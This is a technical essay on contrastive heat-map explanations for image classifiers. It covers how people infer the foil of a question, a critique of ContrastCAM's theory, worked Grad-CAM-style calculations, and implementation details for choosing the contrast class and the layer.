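If the asker doesn't name a foil, can we guess it? Hilton's account suggests that the foil is whatever the asker had expected to happen. Besch and Gerstenberg tested this idea against two others with 200 American participants. They wrote five short scenarios and three variations of each. In one, Sally opens a window, and somebody asks why. The asker might mean:

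- Why did Sally open it, rather than Frank?
- Why did she open it, rather than leaving it shut?
- Why did she open it, rather than turning on the air conditioning?

One group of participants chose the meaning they thought the asker intended. The other three groups never saw the question. The first of these judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did (prior expectation). The second judged which alternative was closest to what happened (closeness), and the third judged what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation). Besch and Gerstenberg then checked how well the share of people choosing each alternative in these groups predicted the share choosing it as the foil:

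| Judgement | Correlation with foil choice | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | 0.58 | 33% |
| Closeness | 0.62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | 0.82 | 67% |

All three judgements predicted the foil, but hindsight expectation did so best, and adding the other two raised the variance explained only to 72%. In a second analysis, of individual choices, closeness and hindsight expectation beat a baseline that treated all three options as equally likely, but prior expectation did not. These results give only limited support to the idea that the foil is what the asker expected beforehand. Learning the outcome seems to change which alternatives people find worth asking about. For example, once we know that Sally opened a window on a hot day, we may infer that she wanted cooler air, which makes using the air conditioning the obvious alternative.

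The study is limited because participants chose from three ready-made foils and there were few scenarios, all about a person's actions. Questions about a classifier differ from these scenarios because the asker may not know what else the network could have predicted.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the foil that people chose most often in 12 of the 15 variations and GPT-5.2 did so in 10, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. No model's expectation judgements predicted its choices of foil better than the equal-odds baseline. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly.

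*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reaches a similar conclusion. It describes three situations in which a system can give a contrastive explanation without inferring the foil, Q: only two decisions are possible, the contrast is always the same, or the person has time to state it. A network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" is in the first situation. An ImageNet classifier is normally in the third, so the simplest solution is to let the user pick Q from the list of labels.

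### The three questions on a classifier

AlRegib and Prabhushankar apply a similar distinction to neural networks. They call their three questions "explanatory paradigms" and label the answers correlation, counterfactual and contrastive. They connect all three to abductive reasoning, in which an explanation is a hypothesis that supports a conclusion. For example, someone can infer that a bird is a spoonbill from its round pink body and straight beak. They can also hypothesize that it can't be a flamingo because it lacks an S-shaped neck, and then decide that it must be a spoonbill. This second kind of reasoning describes what a person might do with the map, since the network made its prediction before anyone chose a foil.

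AlRegib and Prabhushankar's labels are close to McGill and Klein's, but the procedures differ. McGill and Klein's counterfactual question is what would have happened without a candidate cause. AlRegib and Prabhushankar phrase theirs the same way, but they answer it with a sign-flipped Grad-CAM map, without removing the dog from the image. They acknowledge that researchers generally answer such questions by changing the image, but they do not do so because such interventions can be long, complex and impractical.

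McGill and Klein's participants compared one episode with other instances, but ContrastCAM has no flamingo photograph to compare with the spoonbill. AlRegib and Prabhushankar rely instead on the "implicit notion" of a flamingo that the network acquired in training. They treat the contrast as a hypothetical change to the network's parameters that would make it classify this spoonbill as a flamingo, and they use gradients to indicate the direction of that change. The answer therefore depends on what the network learned about flamingos. If it learned to recognise them by the water they stand in, the relevant contrast is with water, even if an ornithologist would choose a different one.

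In their lecture slides *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) match each spoonbill question to a purpose. Answering the child's question explains the decision, answering the ornithologist's helps her assess the network, and answering the one about the fox is supposed to build trust in it. They add that a person needs some knowledge of the classes to ask the last two kinds of question, which fits Keil's point about patchy understanding.

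The slides illustrate the ornithologist's assessment with the map for the flamingo question. The map doesn't highlight the legs, so the slides conclude that "the network does not know about the difference in legs". That may be right, but the network might instead use the legs in a way that the coarse map doesn't show, or rely on them only when the neck is out of view. Changing the legs and measuring both logits would help to decide between these possibilities.

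The claim in the slides that more interaction brings more trust in the network also needs its own evidence. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, tested explanations of software agents on people and found no clear benefit from giving explanations at all. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none.

### Do the three answers make a complete explanation?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar call the three answers together "complete", meaning that they account for every probability in the network. If that were right, the choice of question would matter less, because anyone could produce all three maps instead of choosing one.

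Their argument considers a classifier with only two classes, P and Q, whose probabilities sum to 1:

$$1 = \Pr(P) + \Pr(Q)$$

They write $T_P$ for the features the network uses to decide on P and $T_P^c$ for the features it doesn't use, and likewise for Q. Each class probability then splits into a part where the features are present and a part where they are not. After an application of Bayes' theorem, this gives:

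$$1 = \Pr(T_P \mid P)\Pr(P) + \Pr(T_Q \mid Q)\Pr(Q) + \Pr(T_P^c \mid P)\Pr(P) + \Pr(T_Q^c \mid Q)\Pr(Q)$$

They match the first term to "Why P?", the second to "Why P, rather than Q?", and the last two to "What if?". Replacing the terms with the corresponding maps, they conclude that a complete explanation is the sum of the three:

$$M_{\text{complete}} = M_{\text{why}} + M_{\text{contrast}} + M_{\text{what if}}$$

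The algebra is correct, but it holds for any features, so it can't show that an explanation has identified what the network uses. Given P, either $T_P$ is present or it isn't, so $\Pr(T_P \mid P) + \Pr(T_P^c \mid P) = 1$, and the first and third terms always add up to Pr(P). Suppose that Pr(P) is 0.88 and Pr(Q) is 0.12. If $T_P$ is present in 90% of P pictures and $T_Q$ in 80% of Q pictures, the four terms are 0.792, 0.096, 0.088 and 0.024, which sum to 1. If we replace both features with an irrelevant one that holds for half the pictures in each class, such as whether the picture's file name has an even number of letters, the terms become 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06, which also sum to 1.

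For the same reason, no explanation can maximise all four terms together, although AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that the sum of the three maps does. When the class probabilities are fixed, raising the first term lowers the third by the same amount.

The match between terms and questions is also a stipulation, and it fits badly. The second term, $\Pr(T_Q \mid Q)$, concerns Q's features given Q and doesn't include P, so by AlRegib and Prabhushankar's definition of the plain question, it is the term for "Why Q?". Their definition of a contrastive explanation uses a different set of features, which involves both classes and doesn't appear in the equation.

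The final step, from probabilities to heat maps, needs an argument that they don't give. Their evidence for it is an example from geology. They trained a ResNet-18 network to sort images of underground rock from the Netherlands into four classes (faults, salt domes, chaotic regions and horizons) and made the three maps for a picture of a fault. Between them, the maps highlight the whole picture, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar take this as visual confirmation of the sum. But the "Why P?" and "What if not P?" maps keep the positive and negative parts of the same total *s* in each cell, so adding them gives its size, regardless of sign:

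$$\max(0, s) + \max(0, -s) = |s|$$

Before any rescaling for display, these two maps together therefore highlight every cell whose total isn't exactly zero, even without the contrastive map. The same would be true for an untrained network.

Finally, the proof covers two classes, where there is only one possible foil. Their formal definition of completeness requires an answer for every class the network has learned, which for a spoonbill on ImageNet includes 999 contrastive questions. Producing one map for each of the three paradigms addresses only one of those questions, so the user still has to choose Q. The paradigms are still a useful list of things to ask.

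### An intersection where the question asks for a difference

The set of features missing from the equation raises a second problem. AlRegib and Prabhushankar define the features in a contrastive explanation as those that P and Q share:

$$T_{P,Q} = T_P \cap T_Q$$

They repeat this in the caption to the fault example, where they write that the contrastive explanation highlights an intersection of the fault features and the salt-dome features. But "Why P, rather than Q?" asks for a difference, and Lipton's Difference Condition excludes whatever the two sides have in common. Taken literally, the intersection for spoonbill and flamingo contains the round pink body, which the map is supposed to leave out, and omits the neck shape, which the map is supposed to highlight.

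On a more charitable reading, the intersection contains the places that bear on both classes, and the contrast lies in what the network detects there. For example, spoonbills and flamingos both have necks, and a network may use the neck as evidence about both classes, with different shapes counting for each. This reading resembles the requirement that a contrastive cause assign two values to the same variable. However, the body also bears on both classes, so the definition would need a further step to remove the places where the two values agree.

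The mistake has little effect on the maps, because ContrastCAM never computes an intersection of feature sets and backpropagates a loss that comes from the network's scores. But a viewer who accepted the definition would misread the maps, expecting heat on whatever the birds share and counting heat on a pink body as a success.

### Why a remote foil adds little

Asking why a network labelled a dog "bullmastiff" rather than "golf ball" is legitimate, since both labels are on the ImageNet list, but the answer is almost the same as the answer to "Why bullmastiff?". A contrastive explanation leaves out the features that the two classes share, and a bullmastiff and a golf ball share almost none. The explanation therefore still includes nearly everything that makes the dog look like a bullmastiff.

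A difference between two logits shows this in numbers. Gradients of a difference subtract, so backpropagating the logit margin $y_P - y_Q$ gives each activation map a weight of $\alpha_k^P - \alpha_k^Q$. Before the ReLU, the total in every cell is then the total for P minus the total for Q. (ContrastCAM's loss behaves much like this margin when the network is almost certain of P.) Here are invented totals for three regions of a dog photograph:

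| Region | Bullmastiff | Boxer | Golf ball | Bullmastiff minus boxer | Bullmastiff minus golf ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowls | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Coat | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

In the plain map for bullmastiff, the coat is hottest and the jowls reach 75% of its heat. With golf ball as the foil, the coat is still hottest and the jowls reach 74%. The only visible change is that the grass, which counts slightly in favour of golf ball, loses its faint heat. With boxer as the foil, the jowls become the hottest region and the coat falls to 10% of their heat.

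A real network might give the golf ball class much larger negative totals on the dog, because fur is good evidence against golf balls. Subtracting those totals would make the map hotter on the dog. The map would still cover much the same area as the plain one if the totals were spread fairly evenly. It could look different if they were concentrated on one part of the dog, but the difference would reflect the network's evidence against golf balls, which few people want to know about.

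In AlRegib and Prabhushankar's example, the explanation for "Why bullmastiff, rather than bluejay?" highlights the dog's face, as the Grad-CAM map for "Why bullmastiff?" does. They argue that this contrastive question is relevant while "Why bluejay?" isn't, because the picture contains no bluejay. But if the answer is the same without the bluejay, it is hard to see what the contrast adds. The 2023 slides label some contrastive maps "Same as Grad-CAM" and others "Not Human Interpretable", so a contrastive question doesn't guarantee an informative map.

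### A procedure for choosing Q

The psychological evidence and the arithmetic suggest the following order of work for someone who has a prediction P and has to choose a foil:

1. Check that the question is contrastive. If the asker already suspects a cause ("Is it using the snow in the background?"), they are asking a counterfactual question, and the direct way to answer it is to change the background and run the network again. If they have no candidate, a contrastive map can suggest one.

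2. Use the class that the asker expected. If somebody is surprised by "spoonbill" because they took the bird for a flamingo, Q is flamingo. Ask them if possible. If the class they expected isn't on the network's list, say so, because no map can answer the question as asked.

3. After an error, use the true label. If the network calls a boxer a bullmastiff, P is "bullmastiff" and Q is "boxer". The map should then show what counted for the wrong answer over the right one. It can't show what is missing from the picture.

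4. If nobody is asking, as in a routine audit, take the runner-up, the class with the second-largest logit. The network came closest to predicting it instead, at least by its own scores.

5. To check whether the network relies on a particular distinction, take a visually close class that differs from P in that respect. An expert can supply one, and so can a hierarchy of labels that groups the dog breeds together.

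6. Make the Grad-CAM map for P as well, and compare. If the two look alike, either Q is too remote or the network separates P from Q by the same features that it uses to recognise P. Trying a closer foil is a cheap way to investigate.

Some experimental evidence supports the second step, even when the asker's expectation is only predicted. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which choice a person would probably make and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own decision-making skills compared with explanations that justified only the AI's choice. This suggests that a good guess at the user's foil can be useful, but it doesn't show that heat maps have the same benefit,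 because the tasks were decisions with AI support.

Sometimes the person asking wants a different outcome and has no particular expectation. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues studied explanations of decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests. Users valued contrastive explanations that described how to change the predicted outcome, especially when they wanted to change it. For these users, Q is the outcome they want, and a heat map is at best a partial answer because it marks a region without describing what to change there.

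The runner-up is the easiest foil to automate, and it can mislead in several ways. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the logit margin:

$$\frac{p_P}{p_Q} = e^{\,y_P - y_Q}$$

In the three-class example with logits of 5, 3 and 0, spoonbill is about 7 times as probable as flamingo and about 148 times as probable as fox. If the runner-up is thousands of times less probable than P, its rank may be poor evidence that people would confuse it with P. In other cases, the runner-up may be nearly a synonym for P. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a map contrasting them is likely to show quirks of the labelling.

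Pictures with several objects cause a different problem. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the runner-up to "bullmastiff" may well be a kind of cat. The map then shows why the network chose the dog over the cat, so a user who wanted to know why it chose this breed over another will see the whole dog highlighted. Using the highest-scoring other dog breed as the contrast class fixes this.

These rules can also conflict over how similar the foil should look to the predicted class. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "golf ball", the true label looks very different from the prediction, and the map for "Why golf ball rather than dog?" will probably resemble the one for "Why golf ball?". Dog is still the right foil, because it is what everyone expected. The asker also needs the answer to "Why golf ball?" here, since it may reveal a white ball in the corner of the picture.

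Q can also be a group of classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions people ask about heat maps by whether they name an alternative and whether they concern single classes or groups. "Why husky, and not shih-tzu?" contrasts two classes, while "Why husky, and not other dogs?" contrasts a class with a group. The second question suits someone who wants to know what is distinctive about huskies and has no particular alternative in mind. ContrastCAM as published takes one contrast class at a time, so to answer the second question, a user would have to compare several maps or adapt the method.

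Elisha and colleagues also warn that people misread maps when they don't know which question a map answers. Heat on the fur may help explain why a dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it is a dog rather than a cat. A contrastive map should therefore be captioned with its full question, including both P and Q, and with a note on how Q was chosen if the viewer didn't choose it.

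## Computing a ContrastCAM map step by step

Once someone has chosen Q, a ContrastCAM map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the trained network. The reasoning behind the method starts from the training step that lowers the loss, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar write as

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\partial J(P,y)}{\partial \theta}$$

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, *y* is the label and *J* is the loss. (In practice, the software also multiplies the slopes by a small number, the learning rate.)

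Prabhushankar and colleagues put the foil where the label would be, as if the spoonbill photograph were one more training example with the label "flamingo". Contrast is the change that would make the network call this picture a flamingo, and they use the gradient to measure it:

$$\frac{\partial J(P,Q,\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

Ideally, this change mostly affects the features that separate the two classes in this picture. The network could go on treating the pink body as before, since it already fits "flamingo", but would have to change how it treats the short, straight neck, which doesn't fit.

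Prabhushankar and colleagues assume that the network has a usable notion of a flamingo. They base this on earlier work by Karen Simonyan and others, which they take to show that a trained network has learned a notion of every class on its list. The gradient only roughly approximates the whole change, because training the network until it called the spoonbill a flamingo could take many steps, with a different gradient at each one.

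### The procedure

1. Load the trained network in evaluation mode and prepare the picture as in training. For VGG-16, this means resizing it to 224 × 224 pixels and standardising each colour channel. Evaluation mode switches off dropout, which in VGG-16 silences a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers and would make the map differ from run to run.
2. Run the forward pass and store the logits and the activation maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. P is the class with the largest logit.
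3. Choose Q from the network's list of classes.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss with Q as the target, $J = -\log p_Q$.
5. Backpropagate *J* to the stored activation maps, which gives one slope per cell in every channel.
6. Average the slopes over each channel to get its weight:

$$\alpha_k^{P,Q} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

7. Multiply each activation map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero.
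8. Divide by the highest total, stretch the grid to the size of the picture, and lay it over the picture as colours.

In pseudocode:

```
logits, A = forward(image)        # A has K channels of h × w cells
P = index of the largest logit
Q = index of the foil
J = -log(softmax(logits)[Q])
G = gradient of J with respect to A
alpha = mean of G over h and w    # one weight per channel
M = sum over k of alpha[k] * A[k]
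M = max(M, 0)                     # cell by cell
if max(M) > 0:  M = M / max(M)
else:           report that no cell has a positive total
overlay(resize(M, size of image), image)
```

Replacing *J* with the logit of P would turn this into Grad-CAM. The code for *Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) has the same structure. It builds on an existing Grad-CAM implementation, and the user passes a different class number to get another contrast.

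The forward pass doesn't depend on Q, so each additional foil needs only a new loss and another backward pass through the last few layers. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed the maps for all 999 possible foils of their dog photograph.

### A worked example

A real network has hundreds of channels, few of which have a clear meaning. To follow the arithmetic by hand, take an invented network with three channels on a 2 × 2 grid. One channel detects a pink body, one a straight neck, and one a patch of background that looks a little like a fox:

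$$A^{\text{body}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&4\end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{\text{neck}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{\text{patch}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

So the neck is at the top left of the picture, the patch is at the top right, and the body fills the bottom row. The network averages each map and computes every logit as a weighted sum of the averages:

| Channel | Average | Weight for spoonbill | Weight for flamingo | Weight for fox |
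|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Straight neck | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fox-like patch | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The spoonbill logit is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for flamingo and −1 for fox. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.872, 0.118 and 0.010, so P is spoonbill.

For the Grad-CAM map, the slope of the spoonbill logit in every cell of a channel is a quarter of the channel's weight, because each of the four cells contributes a quarter of the average. The slope is 0.5 for the neck channel, and multiplying it by the activation of 4 gives the neck cell a total of 2. The same calculation gives 1 for each body cell and −0.5 for the patch. (The four totals add up to 3.5, the spoonbill logit, as they should in a network that averages its final maps.) The Grad-CAM map therefore highlights the whole bird, most strongly at the neck.

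For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the loss is −log 0.118, or 2.14. Its slope with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 in the case of Q:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_{\text{spoonbill}}} = 0.872 \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_{\text{flamingo}}} = 0.118 - 1 = -0.882 \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_{\text{fox}}} = 0.010$$

Backpropagation multiplies these slopes by the channel's weights for the three classes and adds the products. The quarter from averaging and the activation of 4 cancel again, which leaves these totals:

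$$\begin{aligned}
\text{neck:}\quad & 0.872 \times 2 + (-0.882)\times(-0.5) + 0.010 \times 0 \approx 2.19\\
\text{each body cell:}\quad & 0.872 \times 1 + (-0.882)\times 1 + 0.010 \times (-1) \approx -0.02\\
\text{patch:}\quad & 0.872 \times (-0.5) + (-0.882)\times 0 + 0.010 \times 1 \approx -0.43
\end{aligned}$$

Only the neck remains after the ReLU. The body raises the spoonbill and flamingo logits by about the same amount, so its two contributions almost cancel, as they should in a contrastive explanation when both classes share a feature.

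The table also gives the slopes with respect to the three logits for two other choices of Q. They are 0.872, 0.118 and −0.990 when Q is fox, and −0.128, 0.118 and 0.010 when Q is spoonbill itself.

| Question | Signal | Neck | Each body cell | Patch | Left after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why spoonbill? | Spoonbill logit | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | Whole bird |
| Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo? | Loss with Q = flamingo | 2.19 | −0.02 | −0.43 | Neck |
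| Why spoonbill, rather than fox? | Loss with Q = fox | 1.69 | 1.98 | −1.43 | Whole bird |
| Why spoonbill, rather than spoonbill? | Loss with Q = P | −0.31 | −0.02 | 0.07 | Patch |

With the fox as the foil, the body becomes the hottest region because it is now evidence both for spoonbill and against fox. The neck is 85% as hot as the body, so the map covers the whole bird, as in Prabhushankar and AlRegib's toy example.

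Prabhushankar and colleagues deliberately include maps like the one in the last row, where Q equals P. *J* is then the ordinary training loss for a picture labelled P, and they interpret the map as showing what keeps the network from being fully confident. In the example, that is the patch, and erasing it would raise the probability of spoonbill from 0.87 to 0.92.

### What the sign means

A positive total marks a region where stronger activation makes Q less likely. We can check this by raising the neck cell from 4 to 5. The spoonbill logit rises to 4 and the flamingo logit falls to 1.375, so the probability of flamingo falls from 0.118 to 0.067. The loss rises by 0.56, from 2.14 to 2.70, close to the 0.55 predicted from the slope.

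Erasing a feature altogether gives a similar result. Without the neck, the logits are 1.5 for spoonbill, 2 for flamingo and −1 for fox, so the network would predict "flamingo". Without the body, the spoonbill logit is still 2 higher than the flamingo logit.

The sign is easy to get backwards because training subtracts the gradient. Raising the probability of "flamingo" here would mean *reducing* the activation in the neck cell. ContrastCAM doesn't subtract the gradient, so its map highlights the evidence against Q. Someone who mistakenly backpropagates $\log p_Q$ instead of $-\log p_Q$ gets −2.19 for the neck, 0.02 for each body cell and 0.43 for the patch. After rescaling, the fox-like patch would be bright red and would look like the reason the bird isn't a flamingo.

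The sign also doesn't show where the probability goes, because *J* rises whenever Q becomes less likely, even if a third class gains instead of P. This hardly matters in the example, where the fox probability is only 0.010.

### The map for "What if not P?"

The sign-flipped Grad-CAM map that answers "What if not P?" needs no foil and no loss. Its channel weights are

$$\alpha_k^{\text{not }P} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\left(-\frac{\partial y_P}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

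In the bird example, this gives −2 for the neck, −1 for each body cell and 0.5 for the patch, so only the patch remains after the ReLU. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024) interpret such a map as showing what the network would base its decision on if the object were absent. They justify this in *Robust Neural Networks* by arguing that negating the gradients "effectively removes these regions from analysis".

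The interpretation happens to be correct here. If we erase the neck and the body, the logits become −0.5 for spoonbill, 0 for flamingo and 1 for fox, so the network would predict "fox" because of the patch.

But the reversed map uses only the slopes of the spoonbill logit, so it can't show which class would win without the bird, or why. Suppose we change the fox class's weight for the patch from 1 to 0. The patch now lowers the spoonbill logit and raises no other, and erasing the bird leaves flamingo and fox tied at 0. The reversed map is unchanged and still highlights the patch, although neither of the tied classes uses it. Or suppose we keep the fox weight at 1 and set the *spoonbill* weight for the patch to 0. Erasing the bird again makes the network predict fox because of the patch, but the reversed map is blank.

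The map reliably shows only which parts of the image count as evidence against P for the network. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, that evidence may well be the cat, and the cat may well determine what the network would predict without the dog. Testing this requires covering the dog and running the network again.

### Gradients with respect to what?

Someone implementing ContrastCAM from the papers alone will run into a contradiction. The 2020 paper defines contrast as a gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and the 2022 article's formula for the channel weights uses a gradient with respect to the weights $W_l$ of layer *l*:

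$$\alpha_k = \sum_u\sum_v \nabla_{W_l} J(P,Q)$$

Taken literally, this doesn't produce a map, because the map needs one number for each activation map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, each with a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of 512 input channels, or about 2.36 million weights in total. Summing the slopes with respect to these weights over the 3 × 3 positions leaves 512 × 512 numbers. Slopes with respect to the activations instead fill a 512 × 14 × 14 block, and averaging over the 14 × 14 positions leaves one number for each of the 512 activation maps.

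Later teaching material supports this reading. In a tutorial from December 2023, AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that their explanations weight activations by gradients with respect to activations, and that they use gradients with respect to weights only to measure uncertainty. A 2022 machine-learning course at Georgia Tech asked students to implement the method, and its handout gives the formula in step 6 above. The handout survives in a student's solution, *Homework Assignment # 7* (Yu, 2022).

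There is one way to rescue the papers' wording. The parameters include a constant $b^k$ for each filter, and raising it by a small amount raises every active cell of that filter's map by the same amount. Its slope is therefore a sum of slopes over the active cells:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b^k} = \sum_{i,j\,:\,A^k_{ij}>0}\frac{\partial J}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This is a parameter gradient with one number per channel, and it is close to what step 6 computes. The explanation in terms of changing the network is therefore more closely related to the procedure for making the map than the formula with $W_l$ suggests. They differ because step 6 also counts the slopes in cells where the filter is inactive.

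### Other choices the papers leave open

The notation *J*(P, Q) doesn't show how the two classes enter the cross-entropy, but the prediction should be the network's full output and the target should be Q, as in Yu's code. P can't be the prediction because it is only a label, which the software can't differentiate. If P were the target, the loss would be $-\log p_P$ for every foil, and all the maps would be identical. This reading also fits the 2020 paper's remark that *J* becomes the training loss when Q equals P.

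The 2020 paper describes the network's output as probabilities, while the 2022 article describes it as logits. The difference matters because PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function, which Yu uses, takes logits and applies the softmax itself. Passing it probabilities applies the softmax twice, which in the bird example would shrink the loss for flamingo from 2.14 to 1.39.

The 2020 paper doesn't mention a ReLU, but the 2022 article includes one. The ReLU visibly changes the map once software rescales it. Without it, rescaling the flamingo totals to run from 0 to 1 gives the patch 0, the body 0.16 and the neck 1. The body then looks faintly relevant, although its total is slightly negative, because the patch's total is even lower. For a map that answers "Why P, rather than Q?", it is better to keep the ReLU. Anyone who also wants to see the evidence for Q can leave it out and use two colours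 that meet at zero.

Other discrepancies affect only the overall scale. The 2020 paper averages the slopes and then averages the weighted maps over the channels, while the 2022 formula uses sums for both. On VGG-16 the two versions differ by a factor of 196 × 512, or about 100,000. Step 8 removes this factor by dividing by the highest total.

That division also hides how strong the signal was. In the bird example, the neck's peak of 2.19 in the flamingo map is about 30 times the patch's peak of 0.07 in the map for Q = P, but both appear in the same bright red. Writing the peak next to each map makes the difference visible. It also helps to check that the peak isn't zero, because Yu's code subtracts the lowest value and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. For a map without positive totals, that means dividing zero by zero.

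### Which layer to use

"The last convolutional layer" can refer to different layers. In the PyTorch version of VGG-16 that Yu prints out, layer 28 is the last convolution, layer 29 is the ReLU that follows it, and layer 30 shrinks the result from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 cells. Yu takes the slopes at layer 28. The Grad-CAM paper describes the activation maps after layer 29. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the documentation of an open-source library of heat-map methods, recommends `model.features[-1]` for VGG networks, which is layer 30 in this version.

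Layer 30 gives a coarser map, with cells 32 pixels wide instead of 16. Layer 28 gives less weight to channels that are active in only a few cells. A small change to a negative value before the ReLU has no effect on the output, so the slope there is zero, and these zeros shrink the channel's average slope over the whole grid. Suppose all the zeros in the bird example were negative values before the ReLU. The neck channel is active in one cell out of four and would keep a quarter of its weight, while the body channel would keep half. In the Grad-CAM map, the neck would fall from twice the body's heat to the same heat. In the map against the fox, it would fall from 85% of the body's heat to 43%. Contrastive questions are often about small distinguishing parts, such as a neck or a beak, so layer 29 is the safer choice.

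For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the library recommends the last block of the fourth stage. It also lists layers for vision transformers, where one has to arrange the patch outputs back into a grid.

The library also accepts custom targets, so a short function that returns *J* for the chosen Q should be enough to turn its Grad-CAM into ContrastCAM. If no target is supplied, the library returns an ordinary Grad-CAM map for the highest-scoring class, without warning that the foil is missing. One optional smoothing method averages maps from flipped and brightened or darkened copies of the picture, which takes six times as long and centres the heat better on the object. This may not help a contrastive map, because the features that distinguish P from Q may lie at the object's edge.

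Even a working implementation may not reproduce the published result. Yu ran VGG-16 on a spoonbill picture from the course, with flamingo as Q, and concluded from the map that the network ruled out flamingo because of the bird's body. The map published by Prabhushankar and colleagues highlighted the neck. Yu's conclusion is only one student's reading of one map, made with slopes from layer 28, and the two maps may come from different photographs. Still, the discrepancy is a reason to try several spoonbill pictures before concluding that the network tells the two birds apart by their necks.

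## What the loss compares, and other signals to backpropagate

The ContrastCAM papers write the loss as *J*(P, Q), but the procedure computes $-\log p_Q$, which does not contain P. Whether the gradient of this loss compares P with Q depends on how it weights each class.

Write $m^c_{ij}$ for the total that Grad-CAM gives a cell for class *c* before the ReLU. The activation maps affect a signal *s* only through the logits, so by the chain rule the map for *s* is a weighted sum of the maps for the separate classes:

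$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c v_c\, m^c_{ij}\Big), \qquad v_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial y_c}$$

Each signal therefore amounts to a list of weights, one per class. Grad-CAM gives P a weight of 1 and every other class 0. The logit margin, $y_P - y_Q$, gives P a weight of 1, Q a weight of −1, and the rest 0.

### The weights behind ContrastCAM

The derivation below doesn't come from the ContrastCAM papers, but it needs only the definitions of the softmax and the loss. Putting one into the other gives

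$$J = -\log p_Q = -y_Q + \log \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

The slope of the first term is −1 for Q and 0 for every other class. The slope of the second term with respect to $y_c$ is $e^{y_c}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$, which is $p_c$. With *p* for the list of probabilities and $e_Q$ for a list with 1 at Q and 0 elsewhere, the weights are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = p - e_Q$$

Separating Q from the other classes gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

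$$p - e_Q = -(1-p_Q)\Big[\,e_Q - \sum_{s\neq Q}\frac{p_s}{1-p_Q}\,e_s\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, Q has a weight of 1 and the other classes share a weight of −1 in proportion to their probabilities. The minus sign in front reverses the signs of these weights, so the map highlights whatever favours the other classes, taken together, over Q. Strictly, the map explains "Why not Q?" and not "Why P rather than Q?", because P is only one of the other classes, although usually the most probable one.

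P's share of the weight set against Q is $p_P/(1-p_Q)$. In the bird example from the last section, this is 0.872/0.882, or 99%, so the map is almost the same as one made with the logit margin. P doesn't have to dominate, since the share is still 98% when P has a probability of 0.55 and Q has 0.44. The loss and the logit margin give noticeably different signals when classes other than P and Q have a substantial probability.

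### When a third class gets into the map

Suppose a fox is standing behind the spoonbill, and the network gives spoonbill 0.50, flamingo 0.05 and fox 0.45. For "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the loss has weights of 0.50, −0.95 and 0.45. Almost half of the weight set against flamingo belongs to the fox, which nobody asked about. Here is the effect on four regions with invented totals:

| Region | Spoonbill | Flamingo | Fox | Loss with Q = flamingo | Logit margin |
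|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's neck | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.48 | 2.5 |
| Bird's body | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Fox's face | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Fox's reddish fur | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | −1 |

The fox's face is the hottest region in the ContrastCAM map, although it has no effect on the choice between the two birds. The fur also stays in the map, even though it favours flamingo over spoonbill. Asking "Why fox, rather than flamingo?" would produce the same map, because the loss depends only on Q.

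This may explain why AlRegib and Prabhushankar's map for "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" highlights the cat as well as the dog's jowls. If the network gave some probability to cat classes, evidence for a cat would count as evidence against boxer. Alternatively, the cat may have affected the two dog logits differently. A map made with the logit margin would help distinguish these explanations.

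Real networks split their probabilities this way. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a padlock that ResNet-50 classifies as a necklace, with a probability of only 0.130. Whistle is next at 0.127, and the fifth most probable class, wall clock, still has 0.069. Someone investigating the error would ask "Why necklace, rather than padlock?". Padlock isn't among the top five, so its probability is at most 0.069, and necklace has at most 14% of the weight set against padlock. The rest belongs to whistles, compasses, clocks and other classes.

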